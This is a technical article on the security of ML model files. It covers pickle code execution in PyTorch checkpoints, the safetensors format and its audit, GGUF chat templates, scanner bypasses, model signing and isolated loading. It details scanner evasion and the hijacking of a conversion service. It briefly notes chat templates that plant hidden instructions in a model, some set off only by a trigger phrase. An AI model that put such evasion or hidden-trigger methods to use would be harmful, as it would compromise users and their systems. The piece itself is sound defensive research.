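A library can make this choice for its users without showing them a message. timm (PyTorch Image Models) is a large collection of image-recognition models and the scripts to train them. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) reports that a malicious checkpoint could run code when someone opened it with timm. The organisation, which passes vulnerability reports to developers, reported the flaw on 5 February 2026 and published it on 30 July. Intruder's *CVE-2026-15679* (2026) gives 20 August as the date of the official record.

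Version 1.0.26 had fixed the flaw in March. According to its release notes, on PyPI's *PyTorch Image Models* (2026), all loading now defaults to `weights_only=True`. This suggests that timm's loading functions had been passing their own value to PyTorch. If so, the change in PyTorch 2.6 had no effect on them for fourteen months. The release also allowed a class from ArgParse, Python's tool for reading command-line options, presumably because timm's training checkpoints include the run's options. In July, version 1.0.28 hardened pickle loading again, though the notes don't explain how.

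OSV has a similar record for PyTorch Lightning, a framework that organises training code. *CVE-2026-31221* (2026) covers Lightning versions up to 2.6.0, which are numbered separately from PyTorch's. According to the record, Lightning's `load_from_checkpoint` method calls `torch.load` without setting `weights_only=True`. That description is incomplete, because PyTorch 2.6 and later use the restricted loader when the option is omitted. Either Lightning passed `weights_only=False`, or the flaw affects only people who use it with an older PyTorch.

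Support for old versions weakens other repairs too. In May 2026, the developers of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs ONNX models, were still converting their last two `torch.load()` calls, at least one of which was in code that generates test data. Their change, *Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls*, falls back to the ordinary loader if the installed PyTorch is too old to have the option. This keeps old installations working, but they have the least protection.

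PyTorch itself may have a gap of this kind. A user reported on Hugging Face that in version 2.12, `torch.export.load` still passed `weights_only=False` when it read weights from PyTorch's newer `.pt2` archives, but no other source confirms this.

#### How training frameworks load their own checkpoints

A training framework has to restore the whole state of a run, which includes more than weights. The transformers library ran into this problem before the new default was released. *Add safe_globals to resume training on PyTorch 2.6*, by an Intel developer named Rogozhkin, fixed it by approving a few NumPy objects, but only while transformers is loading a checkpoint to resume training. Accelerate, another Hugging Face library, had needed a similar change. Users notice nothing and the list of approved objects stays short, which is roughly what PyTorch's developers hoped for.

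Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO models for finding objects in images, offers restricted loading only as an option in *v8.4.126*, and loading remains unrestricted by default. With PyTorch versions older than 2.6, the library silently uses unrestricted loading even if the user asked for restricted loading. This seems a poor choice for a security setting, since an error would at least show users that they don't have the protection they asked for.

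An operator who runs other people's code can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` to make every call to `torch.load` use the restriction, even where a programmer wrote `weights_only=False`. Setting `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` turns the restriction off, but only for calls that don't set `weights_only`. The first variable is probably the most useful part of the system for a cluster where jobs restart unattended. It needs a trial run first, because a job whose checkpoint contains an unapproved class will fail at its next restart.

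### What an approved class can do

Approving a class is much safer than turning the restriction off, but with PyTorch's allowlist, as with Hydra's, the file's author still chooses the arguments. PyTorch warns that the unpickler can also create objects from any listed class and set their state.

Python's documentation includes a file-reading class that reopens its file when loaded. If a user approves this class, the author of a checkpoint can choose which file it opens, even though the class works as its programmer intended. Someone therefore has to read a class's code with hostile input in mind before approving it, and few people will do that to get past an error message.

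The list also applies to the whole process, not just one file. If a program calls `add_safe_globals` to load its own checkpoint, the same class is also allowed in a stranger's checkpoint loaded later. The `safe_globals` block is meant to prevent this by removing its entries when it ends. But if a program loads several checkpoints at once in separate threads, one thread may remove an entry that another still needs. This caused errors for Ultralytics users, so its developers left the entries in place until the process ends. That made loading reliable, but entries accumulate for as long as the process runs.

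The restriction applies only to `torch.load`. `pickle.load` and `joblib.load` still use Python's ordinary unpickling rules, so a program that loads a neural network with `torch.load` and its preprocessing step with `joblib.load` can block the "hello" pickle in the first file and still run it in the second.

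## What does safetensors fix, and what does it leave out?

A safetensors file holds tensors and a short description of them. The format has no way to name a function, so loading a file can't run its author's code unless the reading program has a memory flaw or misuses the text in the file. But almost everything else a model needs is stored in other files, and some of those files can still run code when loaded.

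### An 88-byte model

Suppose a model has a single tensor named `w`, a 2 × 2 grid that holds 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0. Each number is a 32-bit float, which takes up four bytes. According to Hugging Face's *safetensors*, the file starts with eight bytes that give the length of the header. Then come the header and the raw numbers. The header for this model is 57 bytes of JSON:

```json
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
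```

`dtype` is the type of number. The offsets give the tensor's position, counted from the start of the data. Here the tensor begins at byte 0 and ends just before byte 16.

The library pads the header with seven spaces to reach 64 bytes, a multiple of eight, so that a program can use the numbers where they lie without first moving them. The whole file is 8 + 64 + 16 = 88 bytes long:

| Position | Bytes | Meaning |
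|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | Header length: 64, with the lowest byte first |
| 8–64 | The JSON above | Description of `w` |
| 65–71 | Seven spaces | Padding |
| 72–75 | `00 00 80 3f` | 1.0 |
| 76–79 | `00 00 00 40` | 2.0 |
| 80–83 | `00 00 40 40` | 3.0 |
| 84–87 | `00 00 80 40` | 4.0 |

A model with hundreds of tensors has the same layout and a longer header. The header may also include a `__metadata__` entry for free text, such as the name of the framework that produced the weights. Every value in it must be a string.

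### What the reader checks

Hugging Face wrote the standard reader in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The source code in docs.rs' *safetensors/tensor.rs* shows what it checks before it returns any tensor:

| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The header is at most 100 million bytes long and fits inside the file | A file that makes the reader process an enormous header |
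| Each tensor starts exactly where the previous one ended | Many tensors that share the same bytes, so that a small file fills the computer's memory |
| The shape and number type match the number of bytes | A tensor that claims more numbers than the file holds |
| The size calculation doesn't overflow | A gigantic shape that appears to need little or no data |
| The last tensor ends at the last byte of the file | Extra data hidden after the tensors, or missing data |

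Without the rule on starting positions, a header could list a thousand tensors that all point to the same gigabyte. A program that copied each one would need 1,000 GB of memory for a 1 GB file. YAML's repeated references allow a similar attack.

Overflow happens because the computer keeps the size in a 64-bit number, which wraps around to zero when it gets too big. A shape of 4,294,967,296 × 4,294,967,296 has 2⁶⁴ elements, but an unchecked multiplication gives 0. The reader now stops with an error instead.

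The comparison of shape and size is the kind of check that PyTorch's restricted unpickler lacked in CVE-2026-24747.

Because of the no-overlap rule, a safetensors file can't give two names to the same bytes. In a PyTorch checkpoint, two tensors can share one storage, and some language models use the same tensor for reading words and for producing them. Whoever saves such a model in safetensors has to store the tensor twice, or store it once and rely on the loading program to reconnect it.

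### No calls to filter

Neither the restricted unpickler nor the safetensors reader lets a file print "hello". The safetensors format has no way to express a call to `print`, but a pickle does, so the unpickler has to check the name against an allowlist and reject it. This protection depends on the allowlist, the code for each opcode, and every route into the loader. Researchers have already found serious flaws in two of those places.

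Safetensors has no way to express a function call. If someone renamed the 29-byte "hello" pickle to `model.safetensors`, the reader would interpret its first eight characters, `cbuiltin`, as the length of the header. That number is far above the limit of 100 million, so the reader would stop. If someone instead stored the 29 bytes in a valid safetensors file, as a tensor of whole numbers, the reader would return 29 numbers, starting with 99, the code for the letter c.

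A safetensors file can contain malware as data. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 project that hid malware in the low bits of a model's weights, where it barely changes their values. But another program has to extract and run the malware.

A bug in the safetensors reader could still be dangerous, as in any program that reads untrusted files. The likely result is a crash or a misread tensor, because the reader has no code for looking up and calling functions named in the file. An attacker would need a memory-safety bug to run code, and Rust makes those less likely.

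### The 2023 audit

Before making safetensors the default, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI had Trail of Bits, the company behind fickling, audit the library. Two consultants spent the week of 20 March 2023 on it. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) reported ten findings in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*. They rated three as medium severity, three as low, three as informational and none as high, and couldn't determine the severity of the last.

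The main finding was that, at the time of the audit, the safetensors reader accepted extra data at the end of a file. This made it easy to create a *polyglot*, a file that is valid in two formats. One program might load it as a safetensors model, while another loaded a different model from the same bytes. To demonstrate this, the auditors published their report as a PDF that is also a ZIP archive containing four example polyglots.

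The safetensors reader now rejects extra data, and Hugging Face says this prevents polyglots. That claim seems slightly too strong. An attacker could list a ZIP archive in the header as a final tensor of bytes, and many ZIP programs would still find it, though the extra tensor would be visible to anyone who inspected the header.

The auditors also worried about JSON, because its rules don't specify how a parser should handle a name that appears twice. The standard safetensors reader rejected such a header, Python's JSON parser kept the second entry, and a popular Go parser kept the first. The same file could therefore load as different models in different programs. Hugging Face responded by prohibiting duplicate names in the specification, though it warns that some parsers may not enforce this. The auditors would have preferred to replace JSON eventually and to begin each file with a signature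 and a version number, but the format still uses JSON and has neither a signature nor a version number.

By the final report on 3 May 2023, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. The remaining one concerned tensors with no elements, which the developers banned and then allowed again because PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. This is a fair summary for the code that reads safetensors files, but it omits the auditors' finding that the script for converting old checkpoints could run arbitrary code.

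The audit is good evidence about the basic design but weaker evidence about today's code, which developers have since changed, for example to support numbers smaller than a byte. Two people did the audit in five days. They rated the library's memory safety, which matters most for code execution, as strong, and its arithmetic, data handling and documentation as weak.

### Speed, adoption and ownership

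Safetensors probably succeeded in large part because it is fast. The header lists where every tensor is, so a program can read it first and then load only the tensors it needs, which is called *lazy loading*. This is useful when several graphics processors share a model, because each can load its own part. Hugging Face reports that loading BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds with safetensors, compared with 10 minutes for ordinary PyTorch weights.

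The format can also save memory. On a CPU, a program can map the file into memory and use the numbers there, which avoids an extra copy that Hugging Face observed in PyTorch's loader. EleutherAI said this made loading on a CPU around 100 times faster. The speed figures come from the format's promoters, date from its early years, and describe favourable cases. For GPUs in general, Hugging Face says only that loading is as fast as PyTorch's or faster.

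After the audit, the transformers library began installing safetensors by default, and the next planned step was to save models in that format by default. By April 2026, safetensors was the default format for distributing models on the Hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

That announcement, on 8 April, also changed who owns the project. The Linux Foundation, the parent organisation of the PyTorch Foundation, now holds the trademark and the code repository. Hugging Face's two main maintainers still lead the daily work and sit on the steering committee. Nothing changed for users, but a rival company can now rely on the format without depending on Hugging Face's goodwill.

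PyTorch still uses pickle by default for `torch.save` and `torch.load`, according to its May 2026 documentation. The safetensors maintainers are working with PyTorch's developers on using the format inside PyTorch, but for now a researcher who follows the ordinary PyTorch instructions will still produce pickle files.

### The files beside the weights

A safetensors file doesn't contain the model's architecture or tokenizer, so it has to be accompanied by a configuration file or Python code. Hugging Face acknowledges this limit in its comparison of formats, which rates pickle as flexible, meaning able to store custom code, and safetensors as not flexible.

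In a training checkpoint, safetensors can store the optimizer's running averages, which are tensors, but not the optimizer object or the run's other Python objects. Developers can save the simple values as JSON. If they use pickle out of habit, the folder will contain an unsafe file alongside the safe weights, such as the random-number state file that needed a security fix in transformers.

*How to Make Hugging Face to Hug Worms*, a 2024 study by Zhou of Shanghai University (not the researcher who found the PyTorch flaws), showed how easily people overlook these companion files. Zhou examined 33 libraries that worked with the Hub and found 58 unsafe pickle loads in 15 of them. Attackers could reach six of these through the libraries' official instructions. Converting the weights to safetensors would have fixed none of these loads, some of which involved a tokenizer's vocabulary or an index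 of documents for the model to search. In one case, the configuration file pointed to a pickle in a different repository, so the model's own repository looked clean.

The free text in the header needs care too, since FlexTok passed it to a function that called whatever it named.

### Converting an old pickle

As with skops, converting a pickle to safetensors requires loading the pickle first, and an unrestricted loader runs any code in it. The new file doesn't contain that code, but the computer that did the conversion may already be compromised.

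The 2023 auditors found this problem in the library's conversion script, `convert.py`, which called `torch.load` without `weights_only=True`. They described how someone could upload a malicious model to the Hub that would run code there when Hugging Face converted it. They left the severity undetermined because they didn't know whether Hugging Face used the script on the Hub. The developers added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and the auditors marked the finding as resolved.

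Hugging Face did use the script there. It ran a public web page where anyone could enter the name of a repository, even one they didn't own. The service loaded the repository's PyTorch weights, converted them and proposed the new file to the owner through an official account named SFconvertbot.

In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that the conversion service was open to attack. The script's confirmation step didn't protect the service's web page, because that step appeared only when someone ran the script from the command line.

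The researchers first tested a local copy of the service with a model whose pickle printed "hi". The message printed, but the script then stopped because the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%. An attacker could bypass this check because the pickle's code ran first, in the same process, and could replace the function that compared the sizes. With that change, the researchers also got a malicious model through the real service, which proposed the converted file.

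They then looked at what an attacker could do next:

- The password-like token for SFconvertbot was in the same container as the conversion script, and the container could contact outside servers. An attacker could have stolen the token and proposed changes to any repository under the bot's name.
- Code from one conversion could probably stay in the service and alter the models that other people converted later. The researchers demonstrated this in a similar service of their own.
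- If someone converted a private repository, the attacker could have taken that person's token as well.

HiddenLayer stopped before stealing the bot's token, but asked whether someone else had already compromised the service. Model owners had good reason to trust the bot because it had made 42,657 contributions, and Google had accepted its proposed change to an image model with about 3.8 million downloads a month. Owners would also struggle to spot a malicious replacement, since nobody can compare two sets of weights by eye.

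HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing, so that the company could close the service or add safeguards. HiddenLayer didn't report in its article what Hugging Face changed. PyTorch has since made the line of code that the auditors criticised much less dangerous. The line didn't set `weights_only`, so it uses the restricted loader in PyTorch 2.6 or later.

The person who made a checkpoint is the best one to convert it to safetensors, because they already trust the file. Anyone else should use the restricted loader on a machine without valuable passwords or tokens. If the loader rejects the file, that is a reason to find another copy of the model rather than turn off the restriction.

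### GGUF and its chat template

Like safetensors, GGUF describes its contents instead of giving instructions for rebuilding them. Its metadata also includes the model's settings and tokenizer, which safetensors leaves out, so a program such as `llama.cpp` can run a language model from one file. The program supplies the code for each architecture it supports.

Düzgün describes the layout as a header, a metadata table, a tensor table, padding, and the weights, in that order. Programs read only the parts that the tables point to, so the malware from the November 2026 scan could sit unnoticed after the last tensor. The safetensors reader would have rejected the extra bytes.

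The metadata usually includes a *chat template*, which combines the separate messages in a chat (from the user, the model and sometimes the application) into the single text that a language model reads. The template labels each message's author with markers the model learned in training. These markers differ between models, so each model needs its own template.

GGUF is designed as a data format, but the template inside it is a small Jinja program that can loop over the messages, test conditions and evaluate expressions. The runtime executes it before every reply. Repositories with safetensors weights include such a template too, in `tokenizer_config.json` or a separate file, so choosing safetensors doesn't avoid it.

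#### Plain and sandboxed rendering

The danger depends on what the template's expressions can access. With plain Jinja2 in Python, an expression can use Python's internals to reach a function that runs commands, as in the intrusion at Hugging Face.

Jinja2 also has a sandbox, which runs the same template language but checks each attribute access and call, and blocks those that lead into Python's internals. Ordinary chat templates never need those internals, so they still work.

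The library `llama-cpp-python`, which lets Python programs use `llama.cpp`, originally rendered templates from GGUF files with plain Jinja2. A template in an untrusted model could therefore run any Python code when the library prepared a chat. The developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2024-34359, in version 0.2.72 in May 2024 by switching to Jinja2's sandbox. The flaw was entirely in how the library rendered templates, so the file format and legitimate templates didn't have to change.

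The sandbox is a filter, like PyTorch's restricted unpickler, so it is safe only if it blocks every dangerous path. Runtimes written in C++ can avoid the problem more thoroughly. According to Düzgün, they use a limited template engine with no Python behind it for the usual attacks to reach.

Templates are meant to add text to the conversation, and neither approach stops them from doing so, so hidden instructions like those in the November 2026 scan still reach the model. Düzgün cites Fogel and colleagues (2026), who tested such templates on 18 models and four runtimes. Some of the templates did nothing until a trigger phrase appeared.

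### ONNX and Keras

ONNX, the graph format that scikit-learn's maintainers recommend for predictions, has no equivalent of pickle's calls to arbitrary Python functions. It uses Google's Protocol Buffers, which Hugging Face lists as limited to two gigabytes per file.

Keras used to save whole models in HDF5 files. *Malice in Chains* (Janus, Bonner and Wickens, 2024) includes HDF5 and ONNX among the formats that attackers can hijack. Keras's newer `.keras` format is a ZIP archive that stores the model's structure in JSON and its weights in a separate entry. Digregorio and colleagues found flaws in Keras's safe mode, which is a reason to treat a stranger's `.keras` file as code.

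### Does safetensors only move the problem?

An attacker who can't put code in the weights can try the configuration, the template or the Python files instead. Palo Alto Networks found flaws in three libraries that could load safetensors weights, and concluded that the formats may be secure on their own, but a lot of code uses them and any of it can have flaws.

Safetensors moves the problem from the weights to files that are much easier to inspect. The weights of a language model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, which is too much for anyone to read. With safetensors, nobody has to read them to rule out hidden code. The files that can still influence what runs are mostly text. A typical `config.json` fits on a page or two and opens without special tools. The pickle inside a PyTorch checkpoint may also be small, but it is binary and sits in the same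 archive as the weights.

Reading a model's files won't always reveal a danger. A tokenizer's vocabulary is too long for anyone to check line by line, and few people will read all the Python for a large new model. Even in a short file, a careful reader could have missed the danger of the setting that made transformers download and run a kernel.

Hashing works better with safetensors than with pickle checkpoints. The hash of the weights still changes at every save, but the configuration, the template and the Python code normally stay the same for the whole run. An administrator can approve the hashes of those files once and refuse to restart the job if any of them changes. Someone who alters the weights between a crash and a restart can still ruin the model or change its behaviour, but can no longer run commands just by naming a function in the weights file.

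## Can scanning, signing or isolation make up for a format that runs code?

Some pickle files have no safe replacement yet. An old model may exist in no other format, and a training framework may need Python objects that safetensors can't hold. Someone who has to load such a file can scan it, check a signature, or load it in isolation. Scanners catch many attacks but miss others, and they flag many harmless files. A signature shows who vouched for a file and whether it has changed since, but a signed file can still be harmful. Isolation limits the damage from any code, including new attacks, but it also blocks access that a training job needs.

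### Reading a pickle without running it

A static scanner reads a pickle's opcodes and records the names the pickle would import, without importing anything. In the 29-byte "hello" pickle, it finds GLOBAL with the names `builtins` and `print` but never looks up the function, so nothing appears on the screen. Pickles that use STACK_GLOBAL take more work because the scanner must track what earlier opcodes put on the stack.

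The scanner then compares the names with a list. Three well-known scanners do this differently:

- ModelScan, from the company Protect AI, uses a blocklist. It passes the "hello" pickle unless someone has listed `print`.
- Fickling uses an allowlist. It translates the pickle into equivalent Python code, which a person can read, and flags imports that aren't on the list. According to Qin and colleagues, the default list permits only a few built-in names such as `set` and `bool`, so an ordinary PyTorch checkpoint sets it off.
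- picklescan has a list of safe names and a list of dangerous ones, and calls everything else suspicious.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with picklescan and tools from Protect AI and JFrog. If their results differ, the Hub shows the most severe label, as Digregorio and colleagues explain.

The blocklists in ModelScan and picklescan both have gaps. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested scanners on 15 functions that an attacker could use to run code, including well-known ones and obscure ones in Python's standard library or common packages. ModelScan caught 7, picklescan 11 and Fickling all 15, though Fickling's score is less impressive because it flags nearly everything.

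A longer list wouldn't solve the problem, because some functions have both harmless and harmful uses. Ultralytics' YOLO models use `getattr` to fetch a method of their detection layer, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function. In their survey of popular new repositories, Qin and colleagues found 21 pickle files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". They inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models, and all three scanners flagged every one. Another 2,998 of the 8,859 files with scan results were labelled "caution", which is too common a label to be much help to users.

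### When the scanner and the loader disagree

Attackers can also get past a scanner that interprets the same bytes differently from PyTorch, by putting code where only PyTorch will read it. This can work even if no function is missing from the scanner's list.

ReversingLabs found that the two nullifAI models on the Hub were compressed with 7z instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, which is probably why picklescan didn't flag them. The 7z format also meant that `torch.load` couldn't open them by default, so a victim would have had to unpack them some other way.

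The pickles inside were also broken. The harmful code came first, and the rest of the file became unreadable soon afterwards. To test the effect, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle that wrote a line of text to a new file, which picklescan flagged correctly. They then inserted one invalid opcode just before STOP. picklescan reported an error and didn't mention the dangerous function, but loading the pickle still created the text file before it failed. This happened because picklescan checked that the whole pickle was valid before looking for dangerous names, while the unpickler runs each opcode as soon as it reads it.

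ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within a day and changed picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

That June, JFrog reported three more flaws to picklescan's maintainers, who fixed them in version 0.0.31 in September. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes them:

- picklescan relied on the file's ending to decide how to read it. If someone gave a plain pickle a PyTorch ending, the scanner tried to read it as a PyTorch archive and failed. `torch.load` looks at the contents instead, so it loaded the file.
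- Each entry in a ZIP archive has a checksum, a number that reveals accidental damage. picklescan stopped with an error if a checksum was wrong, but PyTorch ignores these checksums.
- picklescan compared full module names with its blocklist. If a pickle used something from a submodule of a blocked module, the scanner called it suspicious instead of dangerous.

Digregorio and colleagues also found that scan results depended on the file name. They uploaded the same malicious pickle to the Hub with different extensions. Hugging Face's picklescan flagged it when the name ended in `.pkl` or `.pt`, but reported "not a pickle" when the name ended in `.json`, `.keras` or `.skops`.

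Researchers keep finding such mismatches. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* announced four flaws in the tool. GitLab describes one in which an archive gives two different names for the same entry, so picklescan rejects the archive but PyTorch loads it. Rapid7 lists another bypass in the part of picklescan that reads PyTorch files, affecting versions before 1.0.3.

JFrog advises organisations to reject any model whose scan fails for any reason. This policy would have stopped the broken pickle and the archive with a wrong checksum. It would also reject many harmless files, since ModelScan couldn't finish scanning about a fifth of the files in a test by Qin and colleagues.

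A scan can also finish normally and still miss the attack. A pickle can refer to a callable by number, using a table that Python keeps in memory. Qin and colleagues found that a pickle can change this table and then use the number, so the dangerous name never appears in an ordinary import. ModelScan didn't flag either of their test files, and picklescan flagged them only because it didn't recognise the module that holds the table.

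Their own scanner, DITTO, avoids most of these mismatches by letting PyTorch or another library open the file as usual. DITTO takes over just before unpickling starts and traces the opcodes, using placeholders instead of importing or calling anything risky. It then uses a language model to judge from the trace whether the pickle uses risky names to rebuild a model or to attack. The user still has to choose the right library, because a different one might read a different pickle from the file.

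### How scanners perform in tests

Three studies from 2026 compared the scanners with a new tool:

- Ohayon and colleagues collected 648 harmless and 79 harmful files from Hugging Face to test SafePickle. It calculates what share of a pickle each opcode makes up, and uses machine learning to separate normal from harmful mixtures.
- Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 harmful files.
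- Ali and Case tested ModelShield on 252 harmless and 84 harmful files from an earlier study. ModelShield loads and runs each model and watches its system calls, such as requests to start a program or connect to a server.

In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmful files the scanner caught, and the second is the share of harmless files it flagged.

| Scanner | SafePickle test | DITTO test | ModelShield test |
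|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 100% / 100% | 92% / 5% | 89% / 6% |
| picklescan | 97% / 100% | 100% / 29% | 94% / 6% |
| Fickling | 57% / 14% | 99% / 99.5% | 2% / 100% |
| The study's new tool | 88% / 3% | 100% / 0.7% | 56% / 0% |

The DITTO figures leave out files that a scanner couldn't read.

The older scanners' results vary too much for one figure to summarize. Fickling caught 99% of the harmful files in one test and 2% in another, though the tests shared many files. Ali and Case explain that the version of Fickling they used couldn't read PyTorch archives, which accounts for the missed attacks but not for why it flagged every harmless file.

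Each new tool also did best when its developers chose the metric and the test files. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 score of 90.01% for SafePickle. F1 combines the share of harmful files caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detection and false-alarm rates in the table imply a score of about 82% for harmful files, which still beats the best older scanner's 62.75%. But when the researchers ran SafePickle on the earlier study's files without retraining it, it flagged 39% of the harmless ones, compared with 7% for picklescan. An attacker could probably also hide one harmful call in a large, ordinary checkpoint, where it would barely change the mixture of opcodes. The researchers leave tests of deliberately altered mixtures to future work.

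DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the usual model, it missed 24 of the 92 harmful files, all of them obvious demonstrations of an attack that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker can also write text in the pickle to mislead the model. Qin and colleagues tried this once and the text didn't mislead it, but a single test is weak evidence that DITTO can resist such attacks.

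ModelShield's detection rate was 56%, but 16 of the 37 files it missed only printed a message. Those misses are hard to fault, and it would pass the "hello" pickle for the same reason. The more worrying misses include five files that needed packages the test machine didn't have and four that contained attacks on Windows, while the test ran on Linux. ModelShield could similarly miss code that waits a week or runs only on a certain company's computers.

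### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low. Suppose that one file in 100,000 is harmful, and that a scanner catches every harmful file but also flags 1% of the harmless ones:

```
1 harmful file            1 correct alarm
99,999 harmless files     about 1,000 false alarms
```

Someone who investigated every alarm would check about 1,000 harmless files for each harmful one. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, they would still check about 700.

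Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face, and at least one scanner flagged 565 of them. They checked these by hand and confirmed that 8 were malicious, so there were about 70 false alarms for each correct one. ModelShield detected 5 of the 8.

Harmful files may be more common than the calculation assumes. Between 25 March and 5 May 2026, ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 105,000 Hugging Face uploads, or about one in 2,600. But Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, or about one in 52,500 uploads.

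Hugging Face can tolerate many false alarms if it has staff to investigate them, and one correct alarm may protect thousands of people. An individual user has more reason to ignore a warning that is nearly always wrong.

A company that scans only its own checkpoints could use a short allowlist with few false alarms, because the files come from a few training scripts and use the same names each time. But it would be safer to give that list to a restricted loader, which checks the names as it loads the file. A separate scanner could read the file differently from the program that loads it.

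Restricted loaders also have more trouble with files from strangers. PickleBall, a restricted loader built by Kellas and colleagues, works out the necessary callables from a library's source code. In Ali and Case's comparison, PickleBall blocked all 84 harmful files but also refused 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

### What a signature proves

A publisher can sign a file with a secret *private key*, and anyone can check the signature with the matching *public key*. For models, the usual standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature covers a list of all the model's files and their hashes. For the small ResNet repository described earlier, the list would look something like this, with made-up hashes:

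```
config.json                 9f2c...
model.safetensors           41ab...
configuration_resnet.py     c07e...
modeling_resnet.py          58d1...
```

The signature is in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to change the model or its format. To verify the model, a program checks the signature on the list of file hashes, then hashes each file again and compares the results with the list. The check fails if someone has changed even one character in `modeling_resnet.py`.

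A valid signature shows that whoever controls the key signed these exact files, but not that the files are harmless. If a publisher signs the "hello" pickle, it will pass the check and still print "hello" when loaded. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, gives the example of the SolarWinds attack, in which software with a back door went unnoticed for months, partly because it had a valid signature. Pearcy's employer, HiddenLayer, sells a model scanner and so benefits from the advice to scan signed models as well, but the SolarWinds example supports that advice.

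The user also has to decide whose signatures to accept. OMS allows keys that people create themselves, so an attacker can produce a valid signature under a new identity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) says organisations should check the signer against their own policy before they check the files. That policy can also reject all pickle files, whoever signed them.

#### A published model

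Signing suits a finished model well because its files stay the same, so the publisher only has to sign it once. NVIDIA signs each version of the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. If someone alters a model on a mirror site or in a user's local folder, checking the signature reveals the change.

The signature covers only the files on the list, so any code that `auto_map` fetches from a second repository needs its own.

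The timing of the signature matters too. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle site that signs models automatically when people upload them. This is convenient, but the signature can't reveal changes made before the upload. If signing relies on the publisher's ordinary login, anyone who steals that login may be able to get a valid signature. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, so users can tell whether an insider changed the model in between.

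#### A checkpoint every hour

Kernel measurement has no expected hash for a checkpoint from a running job, but a signature can supply one. If a colleague alters the checkpoint between a save and a restart, the files no longer match the signed list, so the job does not load them.

If a training job saves a checkpoint every hour, nobody can approve each signature by hand, so the job needs access to a signing key or to a service that signs on its behalf. The job also has to hash the whole checkpoint after each save and again before each restart. Large jobs can split the hashing among their machines, and one machine can then sign the complete list of hashes.

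Ideally, the training framework would handle signing and checking without any changes to the researcher's code, which Google (2025) described as a future goal. Until frameworks offer this, each team has to add both steps itself, and if someone forgets to put the check before `torch.load`, the file loads unchecked.

A valid signature also doesn't show that a checkpoint is the latest. Someone could replace today's checkpoint with last week's, which the same job signed. The job therefore needs a trusted record of which checkpoint comes next, or at least a run name and step number in the signed material.

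#### An insider who can sign

Signing stops a colleague who can write to the checkpoint folder but can't use the key. An insider with signing rights can add code to a checkpoint and sign the result, and every later signature check will succeed. Anyone who can edit the training script can get harmful code signed without touching the checkpoint, by making the job produce a harmful pickle, which the job will then sign as usual.

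Harmful code that gets into the job once runs with the job's permissions, so it can also request signatures on later checkpoints. OMS supports short-lived certificates, which make a stolen key less useful, but they don't help while the attacker's code is still running in the job.

A company can reduce this risk by giving each job its own identity and letting a restart accept only checkpoints from that job, so an insider on another project can't supply one. It can also require a second person's signature on a model it is about to release. Neither measure stops an insider with full control of the job, though investigators can at least use the signature to find which identity to look into.

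### Loading in isolation

Isolation doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The user assumes that the file may run anything and loads it where there is nothing to steal and nobody to contact:

1. Start a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) that has a copy of the file, but no passwords, network connection or shared folders.
2. Load the file there, using PyTorch's restricted loader if it accepts the file.
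3. Write the tensors to a safetensors file and discard everything else.
4. Copy out that one file and delete the virtual machine.
5. In the normal environment, check that the tensors have the names and shapes that the model needs, then load them.

This is the conversion described in the previous section, without the token and outside connection that left Hugging Face's conversion service open to attack. A container gives weaker isolation than a virtual machine because it shares the host's kernel, and one version of the fake Qwen2 miner could break out of containers.

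Isolation can fail if the isolated program sends its results back as a pickle, as Python programs often do. Code from the harmful file could replace the result with another harmful pickle, which the trusted program would then load.

Isolation used this way also has an advantage over ModelShield because it doesn't depend on detecting an attack as it happens. If harmful code stays dormant in the virtual machine, deleting the machine removes it, because only tensors are exported. The code could still change the weights before the export, so the model may give bad answers or behave strangely in certain situations, but the model's original author could have trained it to do that anyway.

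#### What isolation costs on a cluster

Converting an outside model to safetensors takes little work. Someone does it once, and every job can then use the copy. The conversion doesn't need a GPU, because the program can load the tensors into ordinary memory.

A training job can't run under the same restrictions, because it needs to read data from shared storage, exchange results between machines over the network throughout the run, and use GPUs. If the job itself opens a harmful checkpoint, the checkpoint's code gets all of that access.

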